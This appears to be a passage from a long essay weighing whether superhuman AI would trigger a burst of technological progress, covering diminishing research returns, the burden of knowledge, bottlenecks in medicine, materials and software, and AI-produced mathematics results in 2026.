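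Thorstad argues that fishing-out would affect AI researchers as well as human ones, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He says any sensible researcher, human or artificial, will soon have made more than its share of the easiest discoveries. He adds that an AI's better memory or faster learning doesn't refute this, because his claim is that a fixed amount of research achieves less as the easy finds disappear.

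Thorstad is right that discoveries get harder for any one mind, but a mind with different abilities may find that few of the discoveries easy for it have been made. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that the supply of easy discoveries would be renewed, but it doesn't settle how large that supply would be at first. Thorstad comes close to granting this when he writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

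Thorstad's argument has more force over many rounds of improvement. If each round needs 10 per cent more research than the one before, the tenth round after the first needs 2.6 times as much as the first, and the fiftieth needs about 117 times as much. Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising. In a famous model published in 1960, the world's population grew to infinity by 2026.

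Like the figures for transistors, some of his other evidence depends on the choice of scale. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But chess strength is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

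The usual reply to Thorstad is that returns do diminish, but AI's research workforce would grow as well. Better software makes each AI researcher more capable, or lets more of them run on the same chips. If this outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems, progress speeds up anyway. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of language models about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in the research effort behind it. Thorstad gives diminishing returns as one of five reasons to ask for much stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion, not as proof that one is impossible, so an estimate of this kind is at least the right sort of answer.

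Some of Forethought's evidence also supports the view that easy discoveries run out. It draws on a survey that measured how much more efficiently computer algorithms handle very large problems than they did decades ago. About a quarter of the algorithm families doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average, but close to half barely improved. In some cases there is little left to find. Mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a list by comparing its items needs a certain minimum number of comparisons, and a method from the 1940s already comes close to that minimum, so even a superhuman AI could not do much better at that task.

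### Used up, or too much to learn?

Thorstad concedes that human research also slows for a reason that might not apply to AI. As a field's knowledge grows, newcomers must study longer before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the 2020 paper, called this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he found that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In a separate study, he found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

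An AI will face the same shortage as people if the good ideas in a field have run out. But if people are slow because they have so much to learn, an AI may avoid this delay, since its developers can train it once and then copy everything it knows.

Extra years of study cannot account for much of the slowdown in chips. Someone who starts work at 33 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a fifth of a career, so a field would need 25 per cent more people to make up for it. Suppose that narrow training and the difficulty of working in teams also halved what each person achieved in a year. The field would then need two and a half times as many researchers, but the chip industry needed 18 times as many, which leaves a sevenfold increase to explain. However, if many of the best discoveries are scattered ones, dividing knowledge among specialists may reduce output by much more than half.

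The mix of researchers may also have changed. Fort and colleagues describe work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that average productivity falls when a growing research sector draws in people less suited to the job. AI could avoid this problem, because developers can run many copies of their best system.

Searches that require no education show that easy discoveries run out even without the burden of knowledge. Computers have spent decades looking for ever larger Mersenne primes, prime numbers that are one less than a power of two. The search requires no new knowledge, but each discovery tends to take more computing than the last, because larger candidates take longer to test and fewer of them are prime. Physical limits have a similar effect. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and an AI would face the same limit on their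 size.

Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac were both 23 when they did their first great work on quantum mechanics in 1925. A lighter burden of knowledge could explain why they were so young, since much of the older physics had suddenly become less useful and a young physicist needed less training to reach the frontier. But the new theory also brought many new easy problems. Both explanations predict a rush of discoveries by young people, so the episode doesn't favour either one.

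Thorstad also argues against expecting too much from knowledge. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, he writes, but humanity collectively has that knowledge already, and it "has only taken us so far". This argument is persuasive for discoveries that a team can make by pooling what its members know, but less so for connections that nobody notices without knowing all the relevant facts themselves.

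A better test would keep the researcher the same. Developers could give one AI everything known in a field and a fixed amount of computing power, then let it work for a long time. If it made many discoveries early and few later, the burden of knowledge could not explain the slowdown, because the AI had nothing left to study when it began. A steady pace where humans had slowed would be evidence that learning had been holding people back. The evidence so far suggests that both effects are real, and that for chips the burden of knowledge is probably the smaller one.

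### Many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to doubt that one brilliant mind could set off a burst of technology. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements and little from famous breakthroughs. The bicycle fits this pattern, since it needed decades of refinement after Drais's first machine.

Hanson took a similar view of intelligence. He argued that a mind is good at many things because it contains many separate tools and a great deal of knowledge, so a single trick is unlikely to make an AI vastly cleverer. In 2018 he added that a few papers in every field collect far more citations than the rest, and that this imbalance is much the same across fields. He took this as evidence that AI research doesn't advance by unusually large leaps.

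If Hanson is right, most discoveries that matter for technology take little brilliance. That would weaken the strong form of the argument for a takeoff, in which AI easily makes discoveries that are nearly impossible for humans. It would affect the weak form less, because a million copies of a merely competent AI could make many small improvements. But people often think of such improvements only while building or using a product, so an AI could not make them all in advance.

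Small improvements also depend on large ones. Nobody could refine the transistor until it was invented, so part of the value of every later refinement is due to the original invention. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion, because human brains are built on much the same plan as chimpanzee brains but can do science. Hanson's view is more convincing as a description of how a technology matures than of how a new one begins.

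### Weaker AI would get there first

If AI improves in small steps, as Hanson expects, slightly weaker systems will have been doing research for months or years before the first superhuman AI arrives. They would probably make many of the neglected and scattered discoveries first, since those require patience and wide reading more than exceptional depth. The remaining discoveries might be hard even for a superhuman AI.

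In the toy calculation with a million possible discoveries and a correlation of 0.8 between the human and AI difficulty profiles, an AI as strong as humans could make 12,900 new discoveries, and one that reached half a standard deviation further could make 50,000. If the weaker AI had the same profile as the stronger one and made all its discoveries before the stronger one appeared, about 37,000 of the 50,000 would remain, or nearly three-quarters.

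If developers covered the same distance in five equal steps, the last system would have about 10,800 new discoveries to make, and all five together would still make 37,000. If the steps took two years, the world would have as many discoveries by the end as if one AI had made them all. If they took fifty years, the result would look much more like ordinary progress. Several small bursts can therefore add up to a fast rise if they follow one another quickly. Forethought makes the same point about AI software. The explosion it projects comes from ordinary improvements that feed back into research and does not require a sudden jump in ability.

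How many discoveries the weaker systems make first also depends on how long they have. An AI that stays the best available for ten years may make most of the discoveries it can, but one that developers replace after three months will leave many to its successor. A discovery can also stay unmade because nobody asks the AI to look for it. Gradual improvement would therefore change when discoveries are made more than how many are made. Progress would start to speed up while AI was still worse than the best humans at most research, and it might not visibly jump when the first superhuman system arrived.

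## The case that ideas are not what holds technology back

Even if superhuman AI made thousands of discoveries, technology might change slowly, because a discovery is only one step towards a working product. Someone still has to run the experiments, build the factory, show that the product is safe and persuade people to use it. Any of these can be a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the pace however fast the other steps become. People who think bottlenecks matter most can agree that an enormous number of discoveries are within easy reach of AI and still not expect technological progress to speed up sharply.

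### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes a year, and AI does a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − p, so the project as a whole speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped. The table gives some values.

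| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 9 times as fast. Making AI's share instant would raise that only to 10, while extending AI to 99 per cent of the work, at the same speed, would raise it to about 50.

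The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the slow part is fixed. If half the work is experiments and AI does the other half 100 times as fast, the project speeds up about twofold. But if AI also chose experiments so well that only a fifth as many were needed, the project would go about 9.5 times as fast. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about how many slow steps superhuman AI could skip.

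The formula also describes how soon one project finishes, not how many finish each year. A country that ran ten times as many drug trials at once would wait just as long for each result, but after that delay it could have ten times as many new drugs a year. It would need ten times as many patients, clinics and inspectors.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that AI may eventually make growth accelerate, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He uses computers as evidence, noting in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet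 nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

Jones also uses the example of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. In his model, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. The speed-up formula gives the same answer if p is 0.02 and AI does that share instantly. This is a good estimate if people use the extra software only for what they use software for now. But very cheap software would probably take over tasks from other industries, such as driving and bookkeeping, and p would then rise.

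In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to model how quickly p rises. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. At that rate, machines double their productivity relative to workers about every 23 years. Automation therefore helps mostly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The figures are preliminary. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure.

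According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), this model forecasts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, or about 0.3 per cent of extra growth a year, and a growth explosion might not be detectable until some time after 2100. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones reaches these modest conclusions without doubting that AI's abilities will keep growing fast.

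But the model can also produce something close to a takeoff. In its fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. So weak links alone don't determine how fast the economy will grow. The forecasts differ because people disagree about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, and data from the past seventy years are little help in predicting that.

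Software development ought to have unusually few bottlenecks, since it needs no factories or clinical trials. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If the whole difference arose because AI did not speed up this other work, writing code would account for about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. The 36 and 56 per cent estimates are rough, because 180 per cent was the largest effect and not the average.

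The obvious reply is that firms had not yet reorganised around the new tools. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many kept the old layout, with machines lined up along a central drive shaft. Large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the work. AI might help managers reorganise faster, but it cannot easily make them want to. A firm that already sells enough software may prefer cutting costs to releasing more.

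### Amodei's tenfold speed-up

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Dario Amodei published in October 2024, makes the best-known argument that bottlenecks will give way, but it also takes them seriously. Amodei suggested that economists should study the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He thinks those returns are often low at first because cells divide and animals age at their own pace, some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow people down.

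Even so, he expected biology to move about ten times as fast. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post, quotes his prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or a "compressed 21st century". Under the formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work or greatly reduce the number of slow steps. Amodei expected it to do both. He imagined AI as a "virtual biologist" that would design and direct experiments as well as analyse their results. He also thought that a few powerful tools drive much of the progress in biology, and that better minds would have found many of them sooner.

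One of his examples was CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Japanese researchers noticed the repeating DNA behind it in 1987. In 2012 scientists showed that the system could be programmed to cut a chosen piece of DNA, and in late 2023 regulators approved the first medicine that used it. Suppose an AI had reduced those first 25 years to one. The medicine would have arrived after 12 years instead of 36. That would have greatly benefited patients, but the speed-up would have been threefold rather than tenfold, because the 11 years of development and testing would remain. Reducing the 25 years to one is also an optimistic assumption, since much of the biology needed to understand the repeats was not known in 1987.

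Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to transform society, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they say they think the pace will depend more on the speed of "human and organizational change" than on AI's abilities. They accuse many heads of AI companies of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will simply remove the bottlenecks, and cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example. This is unfair to Amodei's essay, which discusses such obstacles at length. He and the three researchers disagree mostly about how far those obstacles can be overcome.

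Kapoor and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticise the opposite view. They agree that clinical trials, which take years whatever happens in the laboratory, are a bottleneck to AI curing most diseases, but they object that the conversation usually ends there. They ask whether drug testing could itself become faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations or by redesigning the regulatory process. A bottleneck that comes from the biology of ageing would slow an AI down in every possible society, unlike one that comes from how a hospital handles its paperwork.

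Some of the caution is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals would have been right to wait for independent testing. A more capable AI would presumably build a better tool, but hospitals would still need some way to tell that it was better.

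### Protein structures and new medicines

AI has already had one major success in biology, in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and its database now covers more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). A later version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs.

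Any effect of AlphaFold 2 on the supply of medicines is hard to see. American regulators approved 53 new drugs in 2020, the year it won the main contest for predicting protein structures, and 50 in 2024. But this comparison is very weak evidence, because a drug usually takes more than ten years to go from the laboratory to approval, and almost everything approved in 2024 was already in development before AlphaFold 2 existed.

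A better reason for modest expectations is that drug developers were seldom held back mainly by not knowing a protein's shape. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, most often because they don't work well enough. Often the drug binds to its target, but blocking that target doesn't help patients. Developers could know the exact shape of every protein and still not know which ones to block. AlphaFold therefore sped up one step in a long process enormously, and in such cases the formula predicts a small overall gain.

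Choosing the right target would help more, and AI has begun to do that too. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and kills many patients within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used software to search gene-activity data and published papers for proteins that might drive the disease. The software picked out TNIK, which researchers had mostly studied in cancer, and a second program designed molecules to block it. By 2025 rentosertib was the most advanced drug for which AI had supplied both the target and the molecule. The target looks like a scattered discovery, as defined earlier, because the clues lay in separate datasets and papers.

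| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule, with laboratory tests | 18 months, to early 2021 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 12 months, to early 2022 |
| First trials in healthy volunteers, and preparing the next trial | 16 months, to mid-2023 |
| Trial in patients, up to the first results | 17 months, to November 2024 |

The company considers two and a half to four years normal for the first stage, so AI may have roughly halved it. But that stage took only 18 of the 63 months. Even if the AI had finished it instantly, the trial results would have arrived only about 1.4 times as fast, and larger trials and regulatory review were still to come.

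In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured how much air the patients could force out of their lungs, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. This is promising because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the trial was mainly a test of safety, and with groups this small the difference could be partly luck. Some patients also stopped treatment because of side effects, including liver problems.

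The patients took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial took about 17 months to produce results. Finding suitable patients, opening clinics and checking data took up most of the remaining time. So biology set a minimum of about three months for this trial, and organisation added more than a year. Much of the delay in medicine may also come from organisation.

Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many patients each group needs to give a trial a good chance of detecting a real effect:

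patients per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

The effect size is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial of a drug with a weak effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of one with a strong effect of 0.8 needs about 25. If AI mostly produced drugs that worked very well, proving that they work would take much less time and money. This is probably the best reason to think that better ideas could ease the bottleneck in medicine.

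Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95 per cent sure that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. A trial of 25 people would miss most side effects that rare, however intelligent the drug's designer. A trial must also run for five years to detect a side effect that takes five years to appear, unless someone finds an early warning sign or can predict the effect from the molecule.

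The fastest development of a major vaccine supports both sides. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within a few days, building on years of work on related viruses. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The design took about 1 per cent of the time, so a superhuman designer would have saved almost no time. But the rest took eleven months instead of the usual ten years, because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, companies ran stages of testing in parallel, and the virus spread so widely that a trial of 30,000 people gave a clear answer quickly. Few diseases would attract that much money or produce such rapid results, but vaccine development can clearly go faster than its usual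 pace.

### Materials and factories

Materials science looks easier because new crystals don't have to be tested on patients. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions from its program GNoME, which had identified about 380,000 probably stable crystals missing from earlier databases. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. On the same day, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots choose recipes, mix and heat powders, and analyse the results. The team reported that in 17 days of continuous work, the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds that the team believed to be new.

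In 2024 other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misread the X-ray patterns, and many of the products were known compounds. The robots had removed one bottleneck, slow sample preparation, but the next was identifying what they had made. AI may well get better at that too. But even a new, correctly identified crystal still needs a use, and a battery maker will want to know whether it survives a thousand charges and is cheap to produce by the tonne.

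Production depends on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down. The economics blog Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No one at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill is spread across many employees who each know different tricks and aren't always aware that they know them. A rival with a superhuman physicist but no such workforce could understand the optics perfectly and still make worse mirrors.

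Noah Smith, who writes the blog, thinks AI could change this without being much cleverer than people. A refinery could use cameras, smart gloves and sensors throughout the plant to record what its staff do. AI could then combine the recordings and suggest hundreds of small improvements, and firms that had fallen behind could catch up much faster. In effect, a factory's unwritten skills are a discovery scattered among its workers, and recording them would bring it within AI's reach. But someone has to install the equipment, workers have to accept the surveillance, and many of the suggestions will fail when the plant tries them. Smith imagines improving any production process five times faster than today, but he doesn't claim to have evidence for that number.

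### How many experiments a better mind would need

Smarter researchers waste fewer experiments, and there is some direct evidence of how much this can save. Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about the genes of yeast, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and used the results to update its hypotheses. In 2004 they reported that its method of choosing experiments cost about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment. But people who tried the same task did about as well as the robot, so human scientists could already make most of these savings. How much more a superhuman AI could save depends on how wasteful good scientists still are, which probably varies a lot between fields. Much waste remains in drug development, where nine in ten candidates fail in trials.

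Adam's successor, Eve, took a similar approach to early drug discovery, using each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. King calls the laboratories that followed from it self-driving, because no person has to decide each step. They shorten the slow part of research in a different way, by running experiments around the clock. King writes that AI can already automate the individual components of science but that the difficulty is joining them together, as the weak-link economists would expect.

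Simulation could remove the need for some experiments. Engineers test a new chip on a computer before making it, because they understand transistors well enough for the simulation to be reliable. When the underlying laws are unknown or too complicated to calculate, a simulator has to learn from data. AlphaFold replaced many laboratory measurements, but only after learning from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. Nobody has a comparable record of how whole human bodies respond to new drugs. AI could therefore save the most experiments in fields where people have already done many.

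Some sceptics go further and doubt that more intelligence would help much. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin any long-range forecast. More data can delay this but not prevent it. Smith answers that many phenomena may instead follow what he calls cloud laws, which are regular enough for a machine to exploit but too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Human language seems to follow such laws, since decades of searching for simple rules achieved little and language models then learned to write fluently from examples. If plasmas or turbulent air also follow cloud laws, AI could learn to control them, which would be a discovery beyond human reach with direct practical uses. That is still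 a guess, and language was an unusually favourable case because people had already written trillions of words for models to learn from.

Having many ideas partly offsets bottlenecks, because researchers can start with the ones that are quick to test. An AI with ten thousand promising treatments could begin with those that use drugs already on the market, whose safety doctors know well. Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome was a treatment of this kind. Human researchers can do the same, but they have fewer ideas and run out of quick ones sooner. The first discoveries in a burst might therefore reach the public faster than the average time for past discoveries suggests, and later ones more slowly.

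### What the new theorems are good for

AI has made discoveries fastest in mathematics because the field needs no laboratories, but it is unclear whether those discoveries will lead to new technology. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results at once. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history, but two days later he added that he knew of no direct practical implications for any of the results.

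A new method for computing the Fourier transform, for example, is a theoretical breakthrough that engineers have no reason to use. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners use it constantly. For a signal of n numbers, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and for about sixty years nobody had done better. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, on the order of 0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, that reduces the count by at most a few parts in a trillion, and the method's extra overhead would almost certainly outweigh the saving. The result matters in theory because it shows that n log n was not a real limit.

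The following month, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out a kind of quantum advantage that most experts never expected to exist, and Aaronson explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that it does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

Aaronson objected to people dismissing the October results as useless. He argued that mathematics eventually advances science and technology, and that some of the new ideas would prove practical once people understood them. In one famous precedent, a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 became the basis in 1977 of RSA, an encryption method that still protects much of the internet. But such cases are easy to remember, and far more theorems have never found a use. A theorem that takes two centuries to become useful would also not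 help a takeoff.

The delay might be much shorter with AI, since it arose partly because nobody who needed the theorem knew about it. A widely read AI should be good at finding scattered discoveries like this, where a known theorem applies to a practical problem. But human understanding could become a bottleneck. When OpenAI released the results, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on a problem that one of them solved, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. The only way to avoid waiting for people to understand the ideas is to let AI apply them too.

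Encryption soon provided a case with practical consequences. Large quantum computers could break RSA, so governments have been moving to newer "post-quantum" methods. Many of these rely on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. To keep the keys short, the designers used lattices with extra mathematical structure. On 30 November 2026, Aaronson reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI at Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves these structured problems far faster than experts had thought possible.

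Nobody can use the attack yet. It needs a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist, and even on one it would be impractically slow in its present form. Existing systems also tend to combine the lattice methods with older ones. But the discovery is already changing how some experts judge a technology that governments are now installing. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on lattices without the extra structure, which need longer keys, and Anthropic itself said the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

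Installing replacement encryption takes much longer. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and it was unclear whether they were referring to Anthropic's result. The National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, but its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Under an executive order from June, organisations have until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2031 to replace digital signatures, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. The replacement methods already exist, so almost all of that time is for finding old equipment, buying new equipment and testing it.

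Attackers don't have to wait for any of this. Jones warns that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to disable the whole chain. A new attack on encryption has to work only once, without the series of tests that a new medicine must pass before it helps anyone. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later.

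## What AI found in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratories, so a burst of discoveries there would be visible without the bottlenecks that slow medicine and manufacturing. Mathematicians also keep good lists of open problems. Thousands of these have an exact statement and a known date, and some have gone unsolved for generations. This makes mathematics the first large test of whether there are many discoveries within easy reach of AI but not of humans.

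If some discoveries are within easy reach of AI but not of humans, a new model should solve many long-open problems with little computing power soon after its developers build it. The solutions should come from many fields, unless the model differs from human mathematicians in only one. Most of the problems it doesn't solve quickly should then stay unsolved until a stronger or different model comes along. If AI merely added to the number of human mathematicians, its results would instead rise steadily with the computing power used, and the problems people had worked on hardest would be solved last.

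### From obscure problems to famous ones

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

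In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. The claim drew a backlash because the model had only found solutions already in print, and he deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In December, people with little or no mathematical training began posting AI-written solutions of their own. According to Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, the first few also turned out to exist in earlier work, but in January models began to produce new proofs. By late March, people had solved about 50 Erdős problems with AI's help, according to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026).

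Hardly anyone had tried many of those 50, so solving them was weak evidence of AI's ability. But in April GPT-5.4 solved Problem 1196, which Dahlgren calls the first problem solved by AI that experts had thought about seriously and failed to solve. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a weaker result in his doctoral thesis, compared the first step of the proof to move 37, with which a computer astonished professional players in a 2016 game of Go.

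The next result, on 20 May, answered a question that Erdős asked in 1946. If you put n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid, each point far enough from the edge has four neighbours one step away. If five steps count as one unit, it has twelve neighbours at that distance, because you can go five steps along one direction or three along one and four along the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Bigger grids allow units that give each point even more neighbours, though the number rises extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. More exactly, he thought that for very large n the number of pairs would stay below n to the power 1.01, or to any other fixed power above 1.

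An OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs can exceed n to the power 1.014 for infinitely many values of n. The extra 0.014 is so small that the number of points must grow about three billion trillion times to guarantee twice as many neighbours per point. But any fixed power greater than 1 eventually overtakes Erdős's grids, so his conjecture was false. eWeek reports that the model was general-purpose and that OpenAI had been trying it on a collection of Erdős problems. Testing a model on many problems like this might turn up a discovery that is easy for it.

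Results in other fields followed. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about which transformations built from polynomials have an inverse of the same kind. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more July results, one about sending goods through a network without splitting any shipment and the other about the points where the forces from several electric charges cancel out.

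On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The problems come from areas as far apart as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. The computing used to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, or $200 each.

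That is very cheap, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. If the model failed nine times for every success, and each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost was $2,000 per result.

### Navier–Stokes

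The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Engineers use them constantly, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth has to stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems with a prize of a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proves that a smooth flow can break down because the speed of a fluid that obeys the equations can grow without limit in a finite time. Real water can't do this because it consists of molecules, which the equations ignore. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

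The theorem is therefore secure, but credit for it is disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their research. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mentions a November solution, apparently to the same problem, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. If the accusation is right, OpenAI's system started with some of its rivals' ideas, and its success is weaker evidence of what it could find unaided.

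Navier–Stokes was within the AI's reach, but it wasn't an easy problem for it. The system used 10,000 agents, meaning copies of the model working together, for 88 hours (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026). If every agent worked throughout, that equals about a hundred years of continuous work for a single agent. Scientific American put the cost in the millions of dollars, which is more than the prize.

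### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Nobody outside the company could tell how often the model had failed in the August release, so the October release is much better evidence of how many discoveries are within easy reach of AI but not of humans.

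The model solved or made partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which analysed the release four days later, gives OpenAI's breakdown of these results. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 5.9 per cent of those it tried. For another 27 per cent it solved special cases, such as proving a statement about all shapes only for four-dimensional ones. The remaining tenth were other kinds of partial progress.

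Some of the full solutions settle major questions. One concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no computer program can always tell whether an equation of this general kind has a solution in whole numbers. The October paper extends this result to fractions. Another solution is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself with Anthropic's models on 20 November. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought the October step was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

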